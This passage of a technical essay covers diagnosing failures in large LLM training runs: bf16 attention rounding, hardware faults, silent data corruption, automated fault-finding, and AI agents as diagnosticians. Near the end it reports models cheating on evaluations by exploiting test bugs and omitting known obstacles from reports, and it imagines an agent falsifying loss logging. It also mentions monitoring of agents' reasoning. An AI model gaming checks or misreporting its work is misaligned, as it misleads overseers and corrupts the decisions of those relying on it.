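This explanation didn't cover every failure. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million parameters using a newer version of flash attention. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. The gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher than in a matching run with 32-bit attention.

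The researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and, without any further training, recomputed the gradients of just two attention layers in 32-bit precision. The gradient norm fell by a factor of more than 100, so nearly all of it had been numerical error.

Part of the cause was a rounding error that other developers had found in 2024 and treated as a rare case. Fixing it stopped the blow-up, which would have been enough for a team that only wanted a finished model. But the error in the query gradients in those layers was still 219% of the gradients' size.

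The remaining error came from rounding the gradients of the attention scores to bf16. For each token, these gradients should add up to exactly zero, which cancels anything that all the keys have in common, but rounding leaves a small remainder. In an example the researchers constructed, 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1, which leaves a remainder of −3/1024. All the keys share a coordinate of 65,536 and the scale factor is 1/8, so one component of the query gradient comes out as −24 instead of 0. Restoring the zero sum cut the error from 219% to 0.34% and made each training step 4.7% slower.

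They also tried the code that Qiu and Yao had released. The repair had worked in one small reproduction, but in this one the model stopped learning within the first few billion tokens.

Here the first fault hid the second from anyone watching the loss. Comparing the gradients directly with high-precision ones would have shown both faults at once, but only with inputs from the right stage of training. Developers usually test such code on random inputs, where the errors are tiny. At 23.1 billion tokens, before the gradient norm began to climb, the error in one layer was already 4.5 times the size of the true gradient. Running the comparison on every checkpoint would have caught the fault before it damaged the model.

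### Where the explanations conflict

| Study | Failure | What set it off | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | Slow divergence | High learning rate | QK norm or z-loss |
| Zhang, Garg and colleagues | Divergence | Random tokens in the data | Clean data or QK norm |
| Bai and colleagues | Spikes | Adam's slow average | Lower β₂, which made spikes rarer |
| Chen and colleagues | Late divergence | Drifting output scores and rounding | 32-bit output layer, z-loss and others |
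| Qiu and Yao | Sudden divergence | Biased rounding in attention's output | Attention weights below 1 |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Late divergence | Rounding in attention's gradients | Restoring the zero sum |

These explanations can all be true. Most of the researchers produced a failure by increasing one suspected cause, which shows that the cause is enough to produce a failure in a small model with those settings, but not that it caused the failures in PaLM or OPT-175B.

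Researchers disagree about why attention scores grow. Wortsman and colleagues link the growth to high learning rates and growing parameters, and most remedies are based on the assumption that it comes from the model or the optimizer. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that rounding can also drive it. After the 2024 fault was repaired, typical scores in the worst layers still reached 40,000 to 50,000, but they stayed below 10 in the same model with accurate gradients. If this also happens in large runs, QK norm may often have been masking faulty arithmetic. Qiu and Yao suggest that QK norm works partly by keeping rounding errors from adding up.

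The evidence on noisy data is less contradictory than it seems. Zhang, Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found noise did little harm. That study drew its noise from the whole vocabulary, and they also found this kind of noise the mildest in their own tests.

### What small reproductions do to the order of work

A good reproduction of a failure lets a team test all its suspected causes at once. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes doing this for MIST, a family of models trained on molecules, whose loss sometimes jumped and didn't come back down. The team varied the architecture and settings and compared the results.

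| Suspect | What the sweep showed |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | No effect |
| Learning rate | A much lower rate prevented spikes but gave a worse final loss |
| Weight decay | More of it delayed spikes |
| Tokenizer | Spikes occurred with every one tried |
| Batch size | Smaller batches brought spikes earlier |
| Bad data | Spikes occurred with several shuffles, and no single item was to blame |

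None of these tests depends on another, so the sweep needs only one round. The results are also more informative together. Precision, the tokenizer and individual pieces of data don't appear to cause the spikes, while changing the learning rate, batch size or weight decay affects when spikes occur or whether they occur at all. That pattern points to the optimizer, and the team did reduce the spikes partly by tuning β₂. A team that tried one change at a time on its main run and stopped at the first success would have missed the pattern.

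Small models can also reproduce late-training failures sooner than large ones. Chen and colleagues trained their 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the efficient number for that size. The models appeared to train normally for a long time and then diverged. This training took roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for OPT-175B.

These experiments depend on knowing how to make a small model fail. Wortsman and colleagues used a high learning rate to imitate the effects of larger size. Chen and colleagues combined high learning rates with very long training, but they warn that their results may not fully transfer to spikes that arise in larger models with normal settings.

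The proxy also has to preserve whatever the fault depends on, which the team may not know yet. A narrow model with many layers would be a good test for noisy data, because the effect of noisy data depends on depth and hardly on width. The same model would have missed the oversized initial weights in BigScience's 104B model, which caused harm only in wide layers. In the experiment by Chen, Dong and colleagues, a proxy run of 20 billion tokens would have shown nothing wrong with the loss. No small model could have reproduced the hang that stopped BLOOM, which occurred only when all 48 machines were running.

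So a team often has to search for a proxy before it can use one, and that search may take several rounds. If the proxies all train smoothly, as Marin's did before its 32B run, the team can't tell whether the settings are safe or the proxies are too small. Training models of several sizes and extending the trend can reveal a fault that grows steadily with size, but not one that leaves no sign in the smaller models.

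## Hardware faults: failure counts and automated fault-finding on large clusters

Broken hardware is the most common reason large training runs stop unexpectedly, but it rarely stops them for long. The fault must be in one of a known set of machines, and most machines can run self-tests, so software now finds most faults within minutes without human help.

### Interruptions in two Meta runs

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or to change settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

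| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Unexplained communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
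| Devices on the machine's internal connections | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Other | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |

By these counts, GPUs and their memory caused 64% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. (Meta's figure is 58.7%, because its table lists 148 out of 419 as 30.1% instead of 35.3%.) Engineers had to do substantial work by hand only three times in the 54 days. The OPT-175B team needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months, on a sixteenth as many GPUs.

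Faulty GPUs accounted for a much smaller share of interruptions after Meta fixed particular kinds of failure and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the overall rate also fell, from 3.8 to 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

### Why larger clusters fail more often

An ordinary training run stops when any of its machines fails. If each of N machines fails on average once every M hours, independently of the others, the cluster has a failure every

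M / N hours

Llama 3's training was interrupted 419 times, or once every 3.1 hours. It ran on 2,048 servers, so the average server caused an interruption about once every 6,300 hours, or nearly nine months. A cluster of 12,500 equally reliable servers, with 100,000 GPUs, would stop every 30 minutes. Network links alone could cause failures that often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would first fail within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes.

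The rule also roughly holds when scaling up from a smaller cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, or one every 3.2 days. At Llama 3's size, that rate would mean a failure every 2.4 hours, not far from Llama 3's 3.1 hours. However, the 504 GPUs were newer, and the count includes only faults that leave a GPU error code.

Above 32,000 GPUs, the rule seems to underestimate how often jobs are interrupted. At the later Meta job's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual figure at 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs more network equipment to connect them, which may explain part of the gap.

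At that rate, restarting the whole job after each failure takes too much time. A restart takes up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Meta's solution is to restart only the group of machines that contains the fault while the other groups keep training. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

### How software finds a broken machine

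Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, describe an early automated system, which ByteDance used on more than 10,000 GPUs. It works in five steps:

1. Every machine regularly sends a control program a short message, called a heartbeat, with its status, logs and network traffic.
2. If a heartbeat is missing or contains an error, or if the traffic stops, the control program pauses training everywhere.
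3. All the machines run the same short tests at once. Each one measures the speed of its internal connections and then exchanges data with its neighbors on the same network switch.
4. The control program removes the machines that fail and adds replacements that have passed the tests.
5. Training resumes from the latest checkpoint.

One run lasted several weeks and restarted more than 100 times. The system handled over 90% of the faults by itself. Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run made up the lost steps within another 15 minutes.

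As with the node tests for OPT-175B, testing 1,000 machines takes no longer than testing ten, because each suspect machine provides the hardware for its own test. Apart from exchanges between neighboring machines, no test depends on another machine's result. Testing a new learning rate, by contrast, requires the whole cluster.

ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, saves time at the detection stage. Wan and colleagues report that its checks detect a crashed operating system in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10, a failed network card in 30 and a failed switch in 60. Without these checks, most such faults would show up only when a data exchange timed out, after about 10 minutes.

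When a check clearly identifies a machine, ByteRobust replaces it without further tests. Otherwise it pauses the job and tests the machines. If they all pass, it restarts the job on the same machines, in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the code, and if that doesn't help, it replays the training on groups of machines. These stages run in sequence, but most incidents don't reach the last one. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, immediate replacement resolved 32.5% of failures, a plain restart 22.7%, older code 9.2% and group replay 1.2%. Plain restarts are a common mitigation. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures.

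Hangs need a different method, because every machine appears to be stuck. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, much as py-spy does, and groups identical traces. Most healthy machines will be waiting at the same point. In one example with 16 machines, 12 had finished their calculations and were waiting to combine gradients. Of the other four, one was stuck in a data exchange, one was trying to send and two were trying to receive. These four held successive parts of the same copy of the model, so ByteRobust replaced all of them without working out which was at fault.

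On a job with 1,200 machines, this typically means removing a group of eight to get rid of one or two bad ones. In another case, ByteRobust removed six machines after a hang. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of them had defective GPUs, but training had resumed long before the tests finished.

Salpekar and colleagues narrow the search further by tracing which GPUs are waiting for which others. If GPU A is waiting for B and B for C, but C isn't waiting for any other GPU, C is the likely source of the hang. Their tool analyzes a job with 32,000 GPUs in under 5 seconds. In about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time and otherwise produced a short list that included it. Those test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, so the figure may be lower on a full cluster.

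ByteRobust's resolution times show which faults remain hard. The comparison column gives the time for conventional stress tests alone, without the restart.

| Symptom | ByteRobust, average | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Network error | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| General GPU software error | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes, or no answer |
| Operating system crash | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |
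| Invalid number in the results | 71 minutes | 2 hours, or no answer |

Stress tests did not identify the cause when the fault was in the users' code. An invalid number can come from bad data, a code bug or a GPU that calculates wrongly, and ByteRobust may have to work through every stage to find out which.

### Silent data corruption

A GPU that causes silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) may pass every self-test. The damage can appear later as a loss spike or a failure to converge. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that it can also lower the quality of the finished model without anyone noticing.

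Silent corruption is a regular event in large runs. Google's engineers expected it to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), a report on the company's first Gemini models. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, that is one every eight days, close to Google's estimate even though the chips are different. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so a team that relied on visible failures on such a run would have seen one about every seven weeks and missed the other incidents.

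Whether a defective chip makes a mistake can depend on the numbers it is processing and on its temperature, voltage and age. Meta (2025) says a device may start failing only after months of use. Zheng and colleagues found that only a quarter of the faults they studied had appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, while 40% appeared around a year later. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight known faulty machines, the tests took hours and identified only two of them. This detection rate is probably lower than usual, because all eight machines had already passed a screening that removes the obvious cases.

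The best test is therefore to repeat the training calculation itself and compare the results. But two healthy machines can get different results, because rounding depends on the order of addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. For a deterministic replay, engineers fix the order of every sum, the random seeds and the order of the data, so that healthy machines agree to the last bit and any difference points to a fault. Zheng and colleagues measured no loss of training speed with this method and a 70% reduction in debugging time.

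The AI company Adept used the simplest form of the method. When its engineers could explain a run's results only by faulty hardware, they started the same deterministic job on every machine and waited for one to produce a different result. This takes one round, regardless of the number of machines.

Google has made replay part of normal training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run in which the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums, short codes computed from each chip's intermediate results. This found the faulty machine in a few minutes. In earlier runs the search could take many hours, with training stopped and many possibly corrupted steps to redo. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The other 94% were false alarms, but each required little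 more than repeating a step, so Google could use a very sensitive alarm.

Repeating a step on the same chip can detect an intermittent fault, because the results will differ. If the chip makes the same mistake every time, the results will match, and only a comparison with another chip can detect the fault.

### Finding one bad machine with two groupings

Large models don't fit on one machine, so ByteRobust's last stage uses a form of group testing, replaying a shortened model on groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. Suppose machine 13 is faulty. In the first phase, six groups of four consecutive machines replay the same training, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. The second phase groups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by 6. Machine 13 has remainder 1, so the group with machines 1, 7, 13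 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, which identifies it as the faulty machine.

Neither grouping depends on the other's result, so the team can plan both in advance. The two groupings use the same machines, so they still have to run one after the other. The method assumes there is only one faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

Zheng and colleagues describe a newer system whose second phase depends on the first. It gives two copies of the model the same data and compares them only where one group of machines passes results to the next, which slows training by about 3%. When a group's results differ between the copies, the system replays the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing the intermediate results of every layer. Checking after every operation would have slowed training by 684%, so checking every group this closely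 at once would be wasteful. Training resumes within an hour, after the first phase, and confirming the defective GPU offline takes up to another hour. The system has handled 40 incidents.

### Faults that need the whole cluster

Some problems disappear when engineers test machines separately, as the hang before BLOOM's launch did. The team behind MegaScale had a run that slowed down gradually, although no machine looked slow on its own. The engineers solved it by a chain of deductions:

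| Finding | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Steps took longer, but calculation time was stable | The delay was in communication |
| Network speed was also stable | Some GPUs were starting an exchange late |
| In a smaller test, the late GPU kept changing | No single machine was to blame |
| The variation began in the first half of each step | Something in the code was causing irregular pauses |

The causes included irregular garbage collection, in which a program stops to free unused memory. Nobody had a reason to measure when the exchanges started until they had ruled out a slow network. But most of the evidence came from timing records the system already kept, so each deduction took more time to think through than to wait for data. A larger team might have suspected garbage collection earlier.

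New hardware causes a similar difficulty because nobody yet has a good list of its faults. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on new accelerators, existing alerts often miss new kinds of failure, and diagnosis often requires experts to read logs by hand. A six-hour recovery on 2,048 accelerators wastes more than 12,000 accelerator-hours.

### Faults that come and go

Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it takes about 230 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing the fault. All the GPUs in a cluster can be tested at the same time, but each GPU has to do its 230 runs one after another.

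Replay-based debugging takes much more computation when faults are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that it takes 0.029% of the computation of a full training run if the fault appears every time, but nearly three full runs' worth if it appears once in 10,000 times. Measuring a fault can also make it appear less often. When they added detailed measurements to two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the measurements changed the timing. Rebooting can hide a fault too. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then produced corrupted results again a month later.

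### Hardware errors that look like something else

The 37 numerical failures in Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from seven machines, so each bad machine interrupted training about five times on average. Automation handled most of the job's other failures, but the numerical ones often needed people, and finding their causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, the engineers found that 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, had jumped by more than 10 million. They then identified the server that had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Many processors could have shared the search for the parameters, but the engineers could identify the server only after finding them.

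A wrong result can also cause a crash that looks like a programming error. At ByteDance, a faulty GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert in a model. The program crashed several operations later, at a correct line of code, with a message about mismatched array sizes.

The most misleading hardware faults look like unstable training. Lei and colleagues describe a job on around 10,000 GPUs in which one fault made both the loss and the gradient norm spike. A team that mistook this for an optimizer problem might roll back and lower the learning rate. If the faulty GPU then ran without errors for a week, the change would appear to have worked, and the team would keep training on a defective GPU with an unnecessarily low learning rate.

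Replaying the same steps deterministically on other machines would separate the two explanations, since a spike caused by the original hardware wouldn't come back. This test doesn't depend on any theory about the optimizer, so it can run while other people investigate the software. It needs enough spare machines for at least one copy of the model. The setup also has to match closely, because Zheng and colleagues found that shrinking a job from 128 to 64 GPUs could change the loss more than a faulty GPU did. Software bugs can also cause a mismatch. One of the alarms at ByteDance came from a bug that made the training software read invalid data and write outside its own memory.

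## AI agents as diagnosticians, and what forecasts assume about many copies

Software now finds most broken machines automatically, but when the fault is in the code or nobody can explain a loss spike, someone still has to read the evidence and guess at a cause. AI models have become much better at this kind of diagnosis since 2025. Some of the most direct measurements come from OpenAI, which tests its models on failures its own researchers once had to solve.

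### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It consists of 20 problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. The problems include unexpected drops in performance, odd training metrics and subtle bugs, and some affected the outcome of large training runs.

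The model has to explain what went wrong in a training run. It works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with the relevant code and the run's records. The score is the share of single attempts that succeed, so a model gets no credit for being right on its second try.

GPT-5's reasoning version scored 2%, the highest of the models tested. Solving one problem out of 20 would give 5%, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts. The average doesn't show how the successes were spread across problems, which strongly affects how much running many copies would help. If the model had a 2% chance on every problem, 100 independent attempts at a problem would have an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer. If it solved one problem in 40% of its attempts and never solved the others, 100 copies would still solve only that one.

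Even in the first case, someone has to recognize the right answer. A hundred attempts would produce about two correct explanations and 98 wrong ones. Sorting them is easy if each check takes seconds, as comparing SmolLM3's starting weights would have. If each check needs a full-scale replay, the correct explanations may go unrecognized for months.

OpenAI later dropped the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a review found some problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. The replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to fix them. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September 2026, which matches 32 of 41.

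The rise from 2% to 78% overstates the progress, because the new test includes bugs that took only hours to solve and the old one included problems no model could have solved. Still, a model that can explain most of the bugs that held up experienced researchers is clearly useful. OpenAI placed the score below its indicator for High capability in AI self-improvement. Its framework defines a High model as one that helps about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

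The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17 and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that it is the company's first externally deployed model to do so. The rating covers more than debugging, so it doesn't show how many more bugs the new model can explain.

### What fixed evidence leaves out

A test like this starts after people have done much of the work by noticing the failure and choosing which records to put in the container. In the time model, a diagnosis takes D + R(h + w). The score mainly reflects the quality of the agent's thinking, which affects h and perhaps R. It gives little information about how soon the agent would notice a failure (D) and none about the wait for a test (w).

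Some of the failures in the logbooks would suit this format. A model reading the settings of OPT-175B's restarts could have noticed that β₁ was still 0.9 when the team thought it was testing SGD. The flash attention failure would not have suited it, because ordinary run records wouldn't have contained the measurements Qiu and Yao used to find the cause. Missing measurements of this kind may explain why some of the OpenAI-Proof problems were unsolvable, though other gaps in the container could also explain it.

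The newer test covers a little of the detection stage. In six of its tasks, the model must rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments in real experiments, without a hint about what to look for.

Two other tests in the same suite make the agent choose experiments and wait for the results. In NanoGPT, it gets one H100 GPU and has to train a small language model to a target score as fast as possible. The reward is

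(t₀ − t) / t₀

where t₀ is the baseline training time and t is the agent's. If the baseline takes 60 minutes and the agent gets it down to 15, the reward is 75%. The best human solution earns 72.38%, equivalent to about 17 minutes. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has one GPU and five hours to improve an existing model's score on a benchmark. If an experiment takes an hour on the whole GPU, it can run only five, so choosing well matters.

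OpenAI reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT but cautions that the task doesn't demonstrate an ability to operate frontier-scale runs. That caution seems right, because the task involves only short waits, and a single GPU can't reproduce a hang that needs 48 machines or a divergence that comes weeks into training.

The Amazon agent that traced a memory crash on eight servers carried out the whole diagnosis, including choosing the first test. But the crash could be reproduced in three minutes, the agent had human reviewers, and one success doesn't show how often it would succeed. A harder test would let an agent request replays on a simulated cluster, count each replay against a budget, and make the agent wait for the results.

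### Many attempts or one long attempt

RE-Bench, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The agents could divide their time among several attempts and keep the best result. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Extra time therefore helped the experts more than extra attempts helped the agents. But those agents are now two years out of date, and the tasks mostly reward tuning a program rather than finding out why one failed.

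In a newer computer security test, the company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ten long hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and solved nine of the ten tasks at least once, while Sol averaged 27% and solved six.

Repeated attempts helped both models, but Sol never solved four of the ten tasks, so its average on the other six must have been about 45%. More copies of Sol might eventually have solved some of the four it never solved, but Astra, the better model, solved at least three of them in the same test. Success is also easier to verify in hacking than in diagnosis. An agent usually knows when it has broken in, but an agent with a plausible explanation for a loss spike may need days of training to find out whether it is right.

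Researchers could compare the two approaches on training failures by giving one agent 100 hours on a bug and 100 agents one hour each, with the same total budget for experiments. The result would probably depend on the bug. The 100 agents should do better at finding a faulty function in a large codebase, because each can read a different part, while the single agent should do better on something like the flash attention failure, where the choice of each measurement depended on the previous finding. Letting the 100 agents share their findings would change the comparison again, because they would then work more like a team than a set of repeated attempts.

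### What laboratories report about their own runs

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. There is no particular reason to doubt this first-hand account, but it doesn't establish how many bugs the model found, how often it was wrong or how long people would have taken to do the same work. "Debugging" could mean explaining an error message or finding a fault that would have taken the team a week to track down.

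Laboratories also use AI to monitor AI agents. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by Astra models inside the company, including the models' written reasoning, and the system pages people who can stop a job. Constant monitoring of a training run could work similarly, with software reading all the records and people responding to alarms. But OpenAI's system looks for misbehavior by agents, so its results are not evidence about how well a model would spot a silent bug.

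According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers by more than ten times. In 2026 METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's summary of that evaluation adds that Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR therefore didn't consider its usual measurement of the model's abilities robust, and relied on other results and incident reports.

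Cheating would be a serious fault in a diagnostician. An agent told to stop the loss from spiking could pass a careless check by changing how the software records the loss. Incomplete reports are a milder form of the problem. Mowshowitz notes that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If one of 100 copies leaves a failed replay out of its report, the other 99 may choose their next tests based on a wrong assumption.

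### The exponent on parallel labor

Forecasts of AI-driven research generally don't model individual diagnoses. They use one number to cover all the reasons why a large group of researchers achieves less than its size suggests. In models by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, and in related work based on growth economics, the number of parallel researchers N is raised to a power λ below 1:

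effective labor = N^λ

If λ is 0.5, 100 copies provide 10 times the effective labor of one, and 10,000 copies provide 100 times as much. Doubling the effective labor takes four times as many copies.

A fixed exponent fits a single diagnosis badly. In the earlier search for one bad change among 1,000, noticing the failure takes 5 days and each round takes 2.5 days, so one tester needs 30 days. The last column of the table below gives the value of λ that would produce each speed-up.

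| Testers | Days | Speed-up | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 31 | 10 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 999 | 7.5 | 4 | 0.20 |

The matching λ falls as the group grows, because diagnosis always takes at least the time for detection and one round. A forecaster who measured λ with nine testers and assumed that it stayed at 0.40 would expect 999 testers to be 16 times as fast as one, when they are only four times as fast.

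The exponent may still be right for a whole laboratory, which is what the forecasts are about. A laboratory with hundreds of small experiments has many bugs at once, and 100 copies could take one each. As long as every copy had hardware for its tests, they would fix bugs at almost 100 times the rate of one copy, so λ would be close to 1. The low values matter most when a failure stops the main run and other work has to wait.

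It is also unclear how well estimates from human research apply to copies of an AI system. New copies don't need months of onboarding, and they can read each other's notes in seconds, which should reduce the coordination overhead that Brooks described. But two copies of a model are more alike than two people, so they are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

Forecasts often treat thinking speed separately from the number of copies, because one researcher who thinks ten times as fast has no colleagues whose work they might duplicate. This is reasonable for work that is mostly thinking, but less so for a diagnosis that mostly involves waiting.

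### The limit set by experiments

Many of these models also include a separate limit, the compute available for experiments. A simple formula shows how such a limit can work:

output = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Here L is effective labor and C is experiment compute, both measured relative to today. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers gives L = 10. If C stays at 1, research output rises to only 1.8 times today's level. With 1,000 times as many researchers it rises to 1.9 times, and no number of researchers can raise it above 2. With 100 times as many researchers and twice the compute, output rises to 3.3 times today's level.

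This is a strict version of the limit. Other formulas let labor replace compute more easily, so the ceiling is higher or disappears. Forecasters disagree about which version is realistic, and the training records contain examples for both sides. BigScience's engineers could have found their oversized initial weights with a line of arithmetic instead of a series of long runs. In that case, labor could have replaced compute almost perfectly. But the OPT-175B team could not have known for certain, just by thinking, that a given learning rate would stay stable for 143,000 steps.

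Full-scale tests now need an enormous amount of hardware. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, said the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. If a failure appeared only at that scale, running nine replays at once would take more than 900,000 GPUs. If it also appeared in a proxy run on 1% of the hardware, the original cluster could run 100 replays at once. Finding such a proxy might be the most valuable use of many copies of an AI agent, and much of that search can run in parallel.

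### Where many copies could save days

Copies could probably help most with detection. BLOOM's layer norms drifted apart for ten days before the engineers noticed, and BloombergGPT's loss stopped improving for seven. A laboratory could assign copies to check every log, layer and benchmark for problems every few minutes. They would also raise false alarms. If each of 1,000 copies raised one a week, there would be about 140 a day, so other copies would have to screen them before they reached an engineer.

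Reading code, which is how an engineer found the GPT-4.5 bug, is similarly easy to divide. Suppose a training system has a million lines of code and a copy can carefully check 2,000 lines an hour. One copy would need about three weeks, while 500 copies would need an hour. Some bugs appear only when distant parts of a program interact, so a second group of copies would have to read those parts together. Neither monitoring nor reading code needs the main cluster, so Zhang's doubts about a larger OPT-175B team don't apply to these tasks.

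More investigators can also supply more hypotheses. A copy that had read all the relevant papers and code might have suggested some of the ideas that BigScience got from outsiders, though only once those ideas were public.

### Where copies would repeat each other or wait

Copies of the same model don't necessarily come up with different ideas. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often settled on a narrow set of strategies on PostTrainBench Lite. With more reasoning effort, models sometimes focused too closely on the evaluation, which hurt their results.

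Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of suspecting the true cause of a failure. If their guesses are independent, at least one of 100 copies will almost certainly suspect it. If the copies think so similarly that 100 of them are equivalent to only three independent investigators, the chance is 27%. A coordinator can reduce this problem by assigning each copy a different part of the system, regardless of what the copies consider likely. Using models from several developers might also help. Neither method guarantees that any agent will think of a cause that is missing from both the coordinator's list and published work.

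Good hypotheses can also accumulate faster than a team can test them. If 100 copies produce 40 plausible causes and the only cluster can test one every two and a half days, testing them all takes 100 days. The copies would then be more useful for ruling out causes with existing logs and checkpoints than for adding to the list.

Some evidence doesn't exist until training reaches a certain point, as with the late divergences of OPT-175B. At that run's 20 seconds per step, reaching a divergence 20,000 steps ahead would take more than four and a half days. Copies of an AI agent could prepare tests and read code during that time, but they couldn't examine the failure until it happened.
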